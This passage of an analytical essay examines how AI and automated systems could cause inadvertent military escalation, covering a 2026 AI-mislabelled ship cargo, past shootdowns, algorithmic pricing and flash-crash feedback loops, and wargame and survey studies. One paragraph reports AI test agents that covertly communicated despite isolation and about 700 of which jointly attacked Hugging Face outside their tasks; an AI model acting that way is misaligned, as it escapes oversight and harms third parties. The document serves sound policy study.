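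Commanders treated the report like any other and began preparing an interception. Four sources told CNN about the preparations. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, two of them said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and that military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, so they called the operation off. The ship continued its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

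People approved every step. The analyst accepted the chatbot's answer and circulated it, and officers believed the report and began preparing to act. The chatbot could not give orders or move forces. Had the boarding gone ahead, it would have been a deliberate act in RAND's terms, though one based on an error, because American commanders would have known that China would object to armed men on one of its ships and would have thought the cargo worth the risk.

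One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". War would still have required China to answer the boarding with force and the United States to respond. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026) finds too little public evidence to tell whether the operation would have led to a clash. The Maritime Executive expected a serious diplomatic incident if the boarding had gone ahead.

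CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", a remark that Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* repeats. Nobody has published the ship's name or the date of the incident. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that it isn't clear what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had added a false interpretation.

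Perhaps the most important missing detail is why officials took a second look. Like Petrov's decision, that second look could have been a safeguard that worked or just luck, depending on whether officials routinely review the evidence before any armed boarding.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. Within two days of the story, the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons called for investigations. Their letter, described in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access. Gulf News also notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failures. News coverage up to early October 2026 shows neither a Pentagon reply nor an announced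 inquiry, so the account still rests on CNN's sources.

In China, the state-run *Global Times* used the story to argue for cooperation. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who warned of the risks of putting speed before verification.

### Would it have happened without AI?

Something very similar happened without AI. In the summer of 1993, American intelligence claimed that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying chemicals to Iran for making poison gas. American warships and aircraft shadowed the ship, and it spent weeks at sea unable to dock before Saudi inspectors, with American advisers, searched it at the port of Dammam and found none of the chemicals. China protested bitterly and demanded an apology, which it did not get, but there was no fighting.

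Intelligence analysts have also mistaken ordinary goods for nuclear ones on their own. In 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were for enriching uranium, when they were actually for artillery rockets. The mistake helped the US government make its case for an invasion, and no late check stopped it. Compared with that case, the 2026 report looks like a success for human review, since people found the error in time.

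That is a fair reading, but it leaves out that human review failed several times before it worked. The report got past the analyst, the system for distributing reports and the first stage of operational planning.

AI may also have made the error harder to see. In 2002 experts at the US Department of Energy knew why their colleagues thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, disagreed, and had their dissent recorded. Someone who receives a chatbot's conclusion in the usual official format may not know there is anything to disagree with. Researchers need experiments on automation bias to learn how much people trust such output and when they should. They can't learn this from the ship's case, because analysts also put their own mistakes into neat official formats.

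The clearest difference is scale. The Pentagon said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months, TechRadar reports. If just one prompt in a million put a dangerous falsehood into a formal report, 20 million prompts would produce 20 such reports, and somebody would need to catch each one. The real rate is unknown, and most prompts probably concern routine matters such as travel budgets.

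CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that there is no single standard for checking AI tools' output. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that the tools add to the pressure to publish quickly. A more careful analyst would have prevented this report, but the structural risk would remain because other analysts would have the same deadlines and use the same chatbot.

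### When to trust the machine

| Case | What the machine did | What people chose | Pressure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | Tracked the airliner correctly | To fire at a supposed fighter | Gun battle, minutes to decide | Iranian anger, then a ceasefire |
| Patriot, 2003 | Classified friendly jets as missiles | To trust the system, and in one case only to make launchers ready | About a minute for the Tornado | No escalation between allies |
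| Indian missile, 2022 | Launched on an unintended signal | To skip a safety procedure | Little, in peacetime | Pakistan protested and held back |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Misidentified the cargo | To circulate the report and prepare a boarding | War with Iran, demand for speed | Officials cancelled the operation |

The *Vincennes* crew would have done better to trust their computer, while the Tornado's crew would have lived if the Patriot operators had doubted theirs. A general instruction to trust machines more, or less, would therefore have fixed one case and made the other worse. Neither the *Vincennes* crew nor the Patriot operators had a quick way to tell whether the computer was right. A second, independent source of information, like the one NORAD's officers had in 1979, might have given them one.

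A later shootdown combined both problems. In December 2024 the crew of the USS *Gettysburg*, another Aegis cruiser, mistook two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea for missiles fired by Yemen's Iranian-backed Houthi rebels. The ship shot down one jet, whose two airmen ejected safely, and narrowly missed the other. According to RecentlyHeard's *Navy Warship Fired On US Fighter Jets Mistaken For Enemy Missiles*, Navy investigators found that the systems that let the ship share tracks and identify aircraft had degraded badly, and that fatigue may have played a role. They still judged the captain's decisions to shoot "wrong when measured across the totality of information available".

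Time seems to matter at least as much as the quality of the machine. The Patriot crew had about a minute, while the officers who planned the boarding evidently had time to reread a document. A cargo ship is slow and easy to find again, so they would have lost little by waiting. If the same false report had been about a truck about to disappear into a city, they would have had less time to check it.

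These incidents usually stayed contained because the side that suffered them held back or was too weak to respond effectively. Pakistan could have fired back but did not, and Iran could do little to the US Navy in 1988. Better software would not have changed these political facts.

### Have autonomous systems escalated against each other?

In a case of automated escalation, two opposing systems would each respond to what the other did without a person approving the responses, and the exchange would grow in intensity or scope. No public evidence appears to document such a case in Ukraine, in the war with Iran or anywhere else.

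Both sides in the war in Ukraine use drones with some automatic guidance, and Ukraine sends interceptor drones against Russian attack drones. But governments chose this war and continue to direct it. When an interceptor destroys an attack drone, neither side treats it as escalation, because both expect it to happen every night.

In the war with Iran, the US military used AI to select targets on a large scale, reportedly for the first time. In late February 2026, an American missile hit a school in Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed. Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026) puts the dead at nearly 200 children and adults.

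The three senators cite public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated location data at Minab. The Decoder, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, describes more ordinary failures: an analyst's note that nobody acted on and computer systems that did not share information. Both accounts could be true, since software that never receives a correction will keep using the old data. But together they make it hard to say that AI caused the strike, which also came in a war already under way.

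Drones have set off exchanges between states, but people made the decisions at each stage. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the base that had launched it. Syrian air defences brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked those defences in response. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike but cancelled it shortly before it was due, and the United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead. Both episodes moved quickly, but in each case a government was able to stop the escalation.

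An incident between allies may be the closest that automated systems have come to setting each other off. The day after the Tornado was lost in 2003, a Patriot radar mistakenly locked on to an American F-16. The jet's warning equipment indicated that a missile battery was targeting it, so the pilot fired at the radar and damaged it. The exchange ended there because both sides belonged to the same coalition and could work out what had happened.

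### Secrecy, selection and small numbers

The public learned about the Chinese ship months later, and only because people talked to reporters. The US government did not acknowledge until 1992 that the *Vincennes* had been inside Iranian waters when it fired. An exchange between two secret autonomous systems, or an AI error that commanders caught early, could easily have stayed out of the public record.

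Publicly known cases are skewed toward failures. Passenger deaths and missiles that land in another country are hard to hide, and a near miss with China is newsworthy. People rarely leak the news that a chatbot correctly identified a cargo of machine parts, or that software helped an anxious officer avoid a mistake. Because the public record includes few of AI's successes and an unknown share of its failures, it can't show whether AI makes dangerous errors more common overall.

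Official inquiries have their own bias, because armed forces usually investigate themselves. India first blamed the equipment, then three officers. Either explanation could suit an institution that did not want questions about how it stores and handles live missiles. Fogarty's finding that Aegis worked well was convenient for the US Navy, which had spent heavily on the system, although the recorded data supports his finding.

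Four incidents are also a small sample, and only one involved the kind of AI that armed forces are now buying. Outside open war, opposing weapons with permission to fire on their own have rarely, if ever, faced each other, so the lack of a documented exchange of fire between them is even weaker evidence of safety than the 77 years without an accidental nuclear war.

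## What happens when rival algorithms react to each other

There is no public record of opposing weapons escalating against each other on their own, so the best evidence on how automated rules interact comes from shops and stock markets. In the simplest case, two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of an old biology textbook to more than $23 million in April 2011.

### Two pricing rules and a book about flies

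*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a researcher in the biologist Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones for more than $1.7 million each. Eisen began to watch the listings.

Once a day, an Amazon seller called profnath set its price for a book at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The two factors multiply to about 1.268, so both prices grew by about 27 per cent a day. Eight rounds took bordeebook's price from $3.5 million to a peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath with noticing the rise. Profnath's price fell to $106.23 the next day, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again 1.27059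 times profnath's.

Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy. It had better customer ratings, so it could hope that somebody would pay extra, and its price had to cover the cost of buying profnath's copy to resell. Neither program had a maximum price.

Prices rise whenever the two factors multiply to more than one. If profnath had undercut its rival by 22 per cent instead of a fraction of 1 per cent, the product would have been 0.99 and both prices would have drifted down. Starting from $134.97, the price passed $23 million after about 51 rounds, which would take about seven weeks at one round a day but less than a minute at one round a second.

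### The same rule with drones

Suppose the two fleets in the drone strait follow standing rules of this kind, and each responds in proportion to the other's last move. The northern fleet sends 0.9 times as many drones as it has just faced. The table shows what happens after the southern fleet starts by sending ten.

| Northern factor | Southern factor | Growth per round | Southern drones after 10 rounds | After 30 rounds |
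|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | × 1.08 | 22 | 101 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | × 0.945 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.9, but counts 10% too many | 1.05, but counts 10% too many | × 1.143 | 38 | 558 |

The northern designers wrote the same cautious rule in every row, always sending fewer drones than they faced. They could honestly call this restraint, but whether the exchange grows or dies out depends on the southern factor, which they don't know. The southern designers don't know the northern factor either. Their own factor of 1.05 is harmless against 0.9, but against 0.96 the exchange would slowly grow.

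The third row may be the most realistic, because a fleet under attack can easily overcount. When both sides overcount modestly, an exchange that would have faded grows faster than the other two. Even in the exchange that fades, the southern fleet sends about 180 drones in total before it ends.

Real fleets would not follow such a simple formula, and they would run out of drones. A limit on one fleet also limits the other. If the northern fleet never sends more than 20 drones, a southern fleet with a factor of 1.2 will never send more than 24 in reply. But a navy that stops at 20 drones may lose the strait to one that doesn't, whereas Profnath lost nothing by dropping its price. Whoever designs either side's system therefore has a reason to leave the limit out or set it high.

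### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Writers on military AI more often cite the "flash crash", in which American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US agencies that regulate futures and shares.

Prices had been falling all day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

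High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They did not want to hold what they had bought, so they sold it again, often to each other. Other traders bought E-minis while selling shares or index funds in New York, which spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

The rules interacted because trading under one raised the volume that the other used to set its sales. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in a minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If they passed contracts back and forth until the volume reached 60,000, it would try to sell 5,400, even though no new buyer had appeared.

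By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' outstanding orders for E-minis had dropped below 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the plunge.

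The pause covered only one market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had traded at about $40, briefly sold for one cent. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, pointed out that the New York Stock Exchange had put Accenture into a slower mode of trading. Orders moved to venues that had not slowed down, and the price kept falling there while the E-mini was already recovering. The venues later cancelled the most extreme trades.

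### What caused the crash?

In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) checked this claim against every order in the E-mini market, millisecond by millisecond. They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash, because orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They also argued that even if the crash would not have happened without him, neither he nor anybody else could have foreseen it.

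Aldrich and his colleagues found the regulators' explanation, a very large order in an already nervous market, consistent with the data. They were less sure that the five-second pause caused the recovery. As prices fell, reports of trades in a large index fund were reaching the market later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to carry a label marking them as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have left because they could no longer trust their data, and come back when they could tell which of it was old. The pause might then have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. They called this idea preliminary, but if it is right, the recovery does not show that a short halt alone can stop a spiral.

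Another paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared trading on 6 May with the three days before. It found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell, contrary to the popular story that their programs ran wild. The slower, more traditional market makers did change theirs. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts at once, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. The same kinds of high-frequency programs had traded with each other on the three earlier days without a crash, so their behaviour alone was evidently not enough to cause one.

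Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen blame a break in the links between markets. In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, they present what they call suggestive evidence that the traders who normally connect Chicago with New York had stopped doing so, which left a large seller with only the buyers in its own market. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, a summary of the research for INSEAD Knowledge, Yueshen estimates that the crash cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, and describes the seller, the supposed culprit, as a victim. He writes that the true cause is still not understood.

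The Amazon case is therefore the better example of two rules reinforcing each other, because much of the flash crash may have resulted from one company using a rule with no price limit on a bad day. Nobody chose that outcome, but the remedy would be a better rule rather than a study of how rules interact.

Experts also could not agree on a cause even though they had a time-stamped record of every order. This is discouraging because, after a clash between two automated fleets, each navy would have a record of only half the events and would keep it secret.

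### The argument for a flash war

The pricing and trading programs followed rules that people had written, but in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for the AI-testing organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating. About 700 of them joined the attack, and the agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised it as outside their assigned tasks. The agents were cooperating rather than escalating against rivals, but no person had ordered what they did as a group. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

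People worried about such effects in weapons long before this incident. In 2018 Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that failures in software for choosing targets, controlling fire or responding to incoming missiles could cascade and lead to automated systems attacking each other by accident. This was his greatest concern, according to ITPro's *Systems 'attacking each other by accident' the greatest risk of military AI*.

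The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, an essay co-written by a serving US Army officer, bases a fuller argument on the flash crash. Each trader who sold in a falling market acted sensibly, but together they made the fall worse. Escalation may likewise be the best immediate move for each of two opposing military AI systems designed to win the current battle. The exchange could then become too fast for people to supervise, or leave them so little time that they approve whatever the software proposes. If this can happen in a tightly regulated market, the essay argues, it could happen even faster on a battlefield.

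The essay makes the crash look faster and more automatic than it was. It describes a fall of over 9 per cent in five minutes, but preliminary slides from CFTC and SEC (2010) staff show that the Dow Jones index was already down 3.9 per cent at 2:40, before the loss reached 9.2 per cent. The essay also names high-frequency trading as the main driver, which is hard to reconcile with what Kirilenko and his colleagues found. Its reasoning doesn't depend on these details, though, because the drone table makes the same point without using a stock market.

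### How far the analogy holds

The analogy is weakest on speed, because a price can change as fast as a message can travel, while a drone has to fly to its target. If the two fleets are ten kilometres apart and their drones fly at 200 kilometres an hour, each reply takes three minutes to arrive and each round takes six. An exchange that grows by 8 per cent a round would then take about three hours to become ten times as large, which is enough time for an officer to notice and telephone somebody. Programs that each took a hundredth of a second to reply would produce the same tenfold increase in 0.6 seconds.

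Some weapons could be set to fire when they detect a radar beam, a launch or a sharp turn, before the other side's drones arrive. The American pilot reacted to a signal of this kind in 2003, when a Patriot radar locked on to his jet. Two fleets patrolling close together under such rules could fire most of what they carry within a minute or so. That would be a flash war, though a small one that would end when the launchers were empty.

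A nuclear exchange seems the least likely setting for algorithms to escalate a conflict before people can intervene. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, which leaves time to check another sensor, as American officers did in 1979. Even a government that expects to lose its missiles has minutes rather than milliseconds to decide whether to launch them.

Cyber operations seem a better fit, because an attack on a network has no flight time. A program that detects an intrusion could immediately cut connections or strike back, and the other side's program could classify this as a new attack. But the whole operation can still be slow, because finding a way into a well-defended network can take a long time. The attack on Hugging Face lasted several days even though software carried it out.

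In other respects a war would be worse than a crash. An exchange can stop all the traders in its market at once, but nobody has that power over two hostile armed forces, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges. Even in 2010, a halt at one exchange did not protect Accenture's shareholders from trading on other venues. The venues could also cancel absurd trades afterwards, but no one can undo the sinking of a ship. And when a share falls to one cent, buyers hoping to profit push the price back up, while nothing as dependable moves two fighting fleets back towards peace.

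A full flash war, in which machines fight a major war before any leader can intervene, therefore seems unlikely with weapons that have to travel. A brief clash that starts an ordinary crisis is much easier to imagine. Suppose the northern and southern cyber defences attack each other for a few minutes one night, and the damage accidentally spreads to a network that carries the south's missile-warning data. By morning, the southern government has lost some of its missile warning. It may conclude that the north is preparing a first strike, which raises its estimate of *p* in Schelling's game. It has hours to decide what to do, but very poor information.

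Its own records would not help much, because a system that only responds will log the other side as moving first every time. The northern system's log would likewise list its opponent as moving first.

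## Wargames and surveys with human participants

Some people decide in advance what automated fleets may do, and others decide after a clash whether to keep fighting. Researchers can study both kinds of decision without waiting for a war. In a *wargame*, players act as a government or a commander and respond to an invented crisis as it develops. In a *survey experiment*, respondents read about a situation, and researchers randomly vary one detail to see whether it changes the answers.

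### Choosing how freely the machines may act

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, draws on a wargame in which players had AI and autonomous systems. Players chose how autonomous their systems were and used the settings to signal resolve and commitment. The autonomous systems' speed led to escalation that RAND calls inadvertent.

Signalling is an unusual reason to automate, since most accounts stress speed or the fear of falling behind. A northern admiral who lets his drones fire without approval shows the south that he means to hold the strait. The signal is convincing because he has made it harder for himself to back down. But he has also given up the minutes in which he might have noticed that a southern drone had merely drifted off course. Any shots his drones later fire would result from a setting he chose as a diplomatic signal.

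RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between rivals, especially signals that one side wants to de-escalate. If the southern drones stop firing, the south may be offering a truce or just reloading, and a person who has followed the crisis has a better chance than a machine of telling which.

One wargame can show that a sequence of events is possible, but it is very weak evidence of how common that sequence would be. By the calculation used for the years without nuclear war, a single game that escalated is compatible with as few as one in twenty such games escalating.

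The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, reached a less pessimistic view by experiment. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises in early 2023 with 29 players, who all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike.

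CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups that differed only in what they knew about Purple's AI. One group knew how it compared with their own, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. Purple's moves followed a script, unknown to the players, that became more violent in each of three rounds. In the first round, players picked three responses to the dispute from a menu of 24. In the second, Purple fired about 40 cruise missiles at Orange bases, killing up to 20 Orange troops and four Green advisers. In the third, it struck Green's early-warning radars, satellites and bomber airfields with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear ones.

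The two groups did not differ significantly in how harshly they responded to the first crisis, which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. Most players in both groups combined military moves with diplomacy or other pressure. CSIS argues that these results go against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

The experiment's design doesn't fully support that conclusion. Purple had AI in both groups, so the experiment compared players who knew about a rival's AI with players who didn't. CSIS itself suggests adding a group whose rival has no AI. No machine made decisions in the game, and Purple's script couldn't react to Green's moves, so the two sides couldn't form the kind of feedback loop that drove up the price of the book about flies. The result is compatible with RAND's, because RAND's players gave machines freedom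 to act, while CSIS's players only read about them.

The sample was also small, with about 15 players in each group. If ignorance about a rival's AI doubled the share of players who chose a severe response, from 30 to 60 per cent, a standard statistical test would miss the effect more than half the time.

One difference did reach statistical significance. In the third round, players who didn't know how Purple used its AI hit back harder, though still with conventional weapons, and argued that escalating would make Purple back down. The other group limited its strikes to leave Purple a way out. CSIS sees a possible new form of inadvertent escalation, in which a state probes a rival to learn its capabilities. Nobody in Schelling's game attacks to learn something, so this would add to the theory if a larger experiment confirmed it.

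Another reason for calm, according to CSIS, is that software trained on past crises would tend to treat war as unlikely, because wars are rare. But that depends on the training data. If half the examples given to early-warning software are simulated attacks, the software won't treat attacks as rare unless its designers correct for this.

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had separate groups of national security professionals play versions of the same crisis. An opponent shot down a crewed aircraft in some games and a drone in others. Players who had lost only a drone tended to retaliate less.

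Real governments have behaved similarly. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. The United States protested, published video of the encounter and continued its drone flights.

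Casualties may affect escalation more than automation does. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, which drew on an expert workshop and scenario exercises, concludes that the choice of target, physical damage and casualties drive escalation, and that it matters little whether a weapon uses AI. If an autonomous drone killed two pilots by mistake, their government would have no reason to be as forgiving as Lin-Greenberg's players were about lost equipment.

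Governments are also tempted to take more risks with drones because drones are worth less to them. If losing a drone is a fifth as likely to provoke a strike as losing a pilot, but a government loses ten times as many drones as it would pilots because it sends them to more dangerous places, the expected number of strikes doubles. A wargame that begins with the shootdown can't measure this effect because its players don't decide whether to send the aircraft.

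RAND's wargame suggested that crewed forces may deter an attack better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an attacker who kills a crew can expect a stronger reply. In the drone strait, a navy that replaces its patrol boats with drones may therefore make incidents more frequent but each one less dangerous.

### Following wrong advice

A person who approves whatever the software proposes has only formally made the decision. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and some of the crews who trusted the Patriot missile system in 2003 probably showed it. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice that deserves trust.

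In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, tested for both errors in an experiment with 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to show automation bias, or trusting AI too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more.

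Soldiers might behave differently from the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at each picture. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished its testing and training.

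In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the estimates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

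Skill may explain part of the gap. During practice, the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, which is barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores makes skill less likely to be the whole explanation. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI may have helped, but say they can't prove it. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

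The study reports a much larger error in the other direction, with both groups rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure looks inflated, because it seems to count people who were right, heard the AI agree and kept their answer as having rejected correct advice. The 702 members of the public did five easy rounds each, or 3,510 in all, and received AI advice in about 45 per cent of their rounds, which gives about 1,580 easy rounds with AI advice. The percentages are based on a total of 1,592, which suggests that they include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer. Their result on wrong advice is more reliable, because a person who switches to the AI's wrong answer has clearly followed it.

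Better software may not solve the problem. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a program misidentifies one aircraft in ten and its operators accept a tenth of its mistakes, so that one identification in 100 ends up wrong. A better program misidentifies one aircraft in 100, but its operators check less and accept half of its mistakes, so that one identification in 200 ends up wrong. But an enemy who learns how to fool the better program will also fool its operators half the time, instead of one time in ten.

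None of these participants had to decide whether to shoot, and most decisions to escalate take longer than ten seconds. In a Carnegie Endowment (2024) exercise, experts worked through a simulated Taiwan crisis with a hypothetical AI assistant. They wanted to know why the system recommended what it did before trusting it, and they weighed its advice against that of the human experts in the room. The exercise also suggested that AI might slow decisions down, because leaders would have to consider whether a video was fake and how AI was shaping their opponent's moves.

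The cadets and the Carnegie Endowment's experts all knew when they were dealing with an AI, but the officers who prepared to board a Chinese ship in 2026 apparently did not. These experiments may therefore make human review look more reliable than it is in practice.

### Giving up the choice in advance

A government may also want to remove its own later judgement from a decision. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a survey experiment with members of the British parliament and the British public. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries, including the United Kingdom, with nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's aid. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

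An automated threat works much like rocking Schelling's boat. Suppose a British government would accept at most a 1 per cent chance of nuclear attack to save Estonia. If a Russian president must give the order to launch, the government might put the chance of that happening at half a per cent and send troops. If it believes that a machine will launch the missiles whatever the president wants at that point, it might put the chance of an attack at 50 per cent and not send them.

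The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, was partly like this, though its purpose was different. Schwartz and Horowitz call it fundamentally defensive because it guaranteed retaliation even if an American first strike killed everyone in charge. It may also have had a calming effect, because leaders who know their country can retaliate without them have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Some of the people who worked on Perimeter later said this was part of its purpose.

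Perimeter automated only the transfer of launch authority to an officer in a bunker, who could in principle have refused to use it, as Petrov declined to believe the warning on his screen. With the threat in the British survey, nobody could refuse. Perimeter was also secret, so it could not frighten an opponent into giving way, whereas an automated threat against NATO could work only if NATO knew about it.

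Such a system makes it harder to separate chosen from unchosen escalation, because the leader chooses a rule meant to remove a later choice. If NATO troops enter Estonia and the system launches its missiles, the escalation is deliberate in that the president chose the rule, even if he now desperately wants to stop the launch. The threat was effective because he couldn't. If the system mistakes an exercise for an intervention, the escalation is accidental because nobody in authority intended the launch. NATO might also cross the software's threshold for launch without knowing where it is, which would be inadvertent escalation on NATO's side.

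An attack on communications could have similar results. CSIS warns that a state trying to disable a rival's algorithms must avoid blinding the rival and setting off a "dead hand". A strike meant to slow a crisis could cut the link between leaders and their forces. Losing that link should not have been enough to trigger Perimeter, which also needed signs of nuclear explosions, but another country's system might have looser conditions.

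Automated threats endanger the country that makes them. If the system had a one in 10,000 chance of launching by mistake each day, the chance of a mistaken launch would be about 0.9 per cent over a three-month war and 3.6 per cent over a year. After such a launch, Russia would face retaliation for an attack its leaders did not want.

It would also have to convince NATO that the system was real and had no hidden off switch. The survey could tell respondents that the threat was automatic, but a real president might be bluffing. If he revealed the software to prove that he wasn't, NATO would learn how to interfere with it.

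Some specialists nevertheless think certain countries should automate more of their nuclear command. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter an attack on Washington. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American arms-control officials discuss why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't. These arguments all concern retaliation, but Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a government could use the same systems to protect a conquest.

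### Small samples, no stakes and the designers' assumptions

Members of parliament and people with a decade in national security are hard to recruit, so these studies are small or rare. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Its 107 experts were a large sample for the field. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, an essay by two wargame designers, criticizes most of the games they reviewed that were presented as analytic for having too few control groups and not adequately measuring whether their results were significant.

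Repeating a game gives a better estimate of how often it escalates. RAND ran a later exercise four times, with participants playing the US president's senior security advisers during an AI crisis. If a game escalated in all four runs, its designers could rule out a true escalation rate below about 47 per cent, compared with 5 per cent after a single run that escalated. But if the players in all four runs had similar backgrounds, such as an American education in strategy, that could still affect every result.

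Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than real leaders. Golda Meir could have lost American help in 1973, a risk that players don't face. Survey respondents who say they would back down over Estonia don't have to justify that choice to Estonians. A game may also be too calm. Players haven't been awake for two days, and they aren't under fire from gunboats, as the crew of the *Vincennes* was when it misread its instruments.

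Designers decide much of what can happen in a wargame before anyone plays. CSIS's script escalated in every round, so its players could not have ended the crisis however well they handled it. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), officials from NATO countries fought an Arctic conflict against a Russia run by AI. The AI had to make a single national decision each turn, which could include several actions. This rule makes a game manageable and is a reasonable way to test an AI as an opponent. But it also means that accidental escalation on the Russian side, such as a submarine captain misunderstanding his orders or a drone firing without Moscow's knowledge, could not happen unless the designers wrote it in.

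## Crisis simulations with language models

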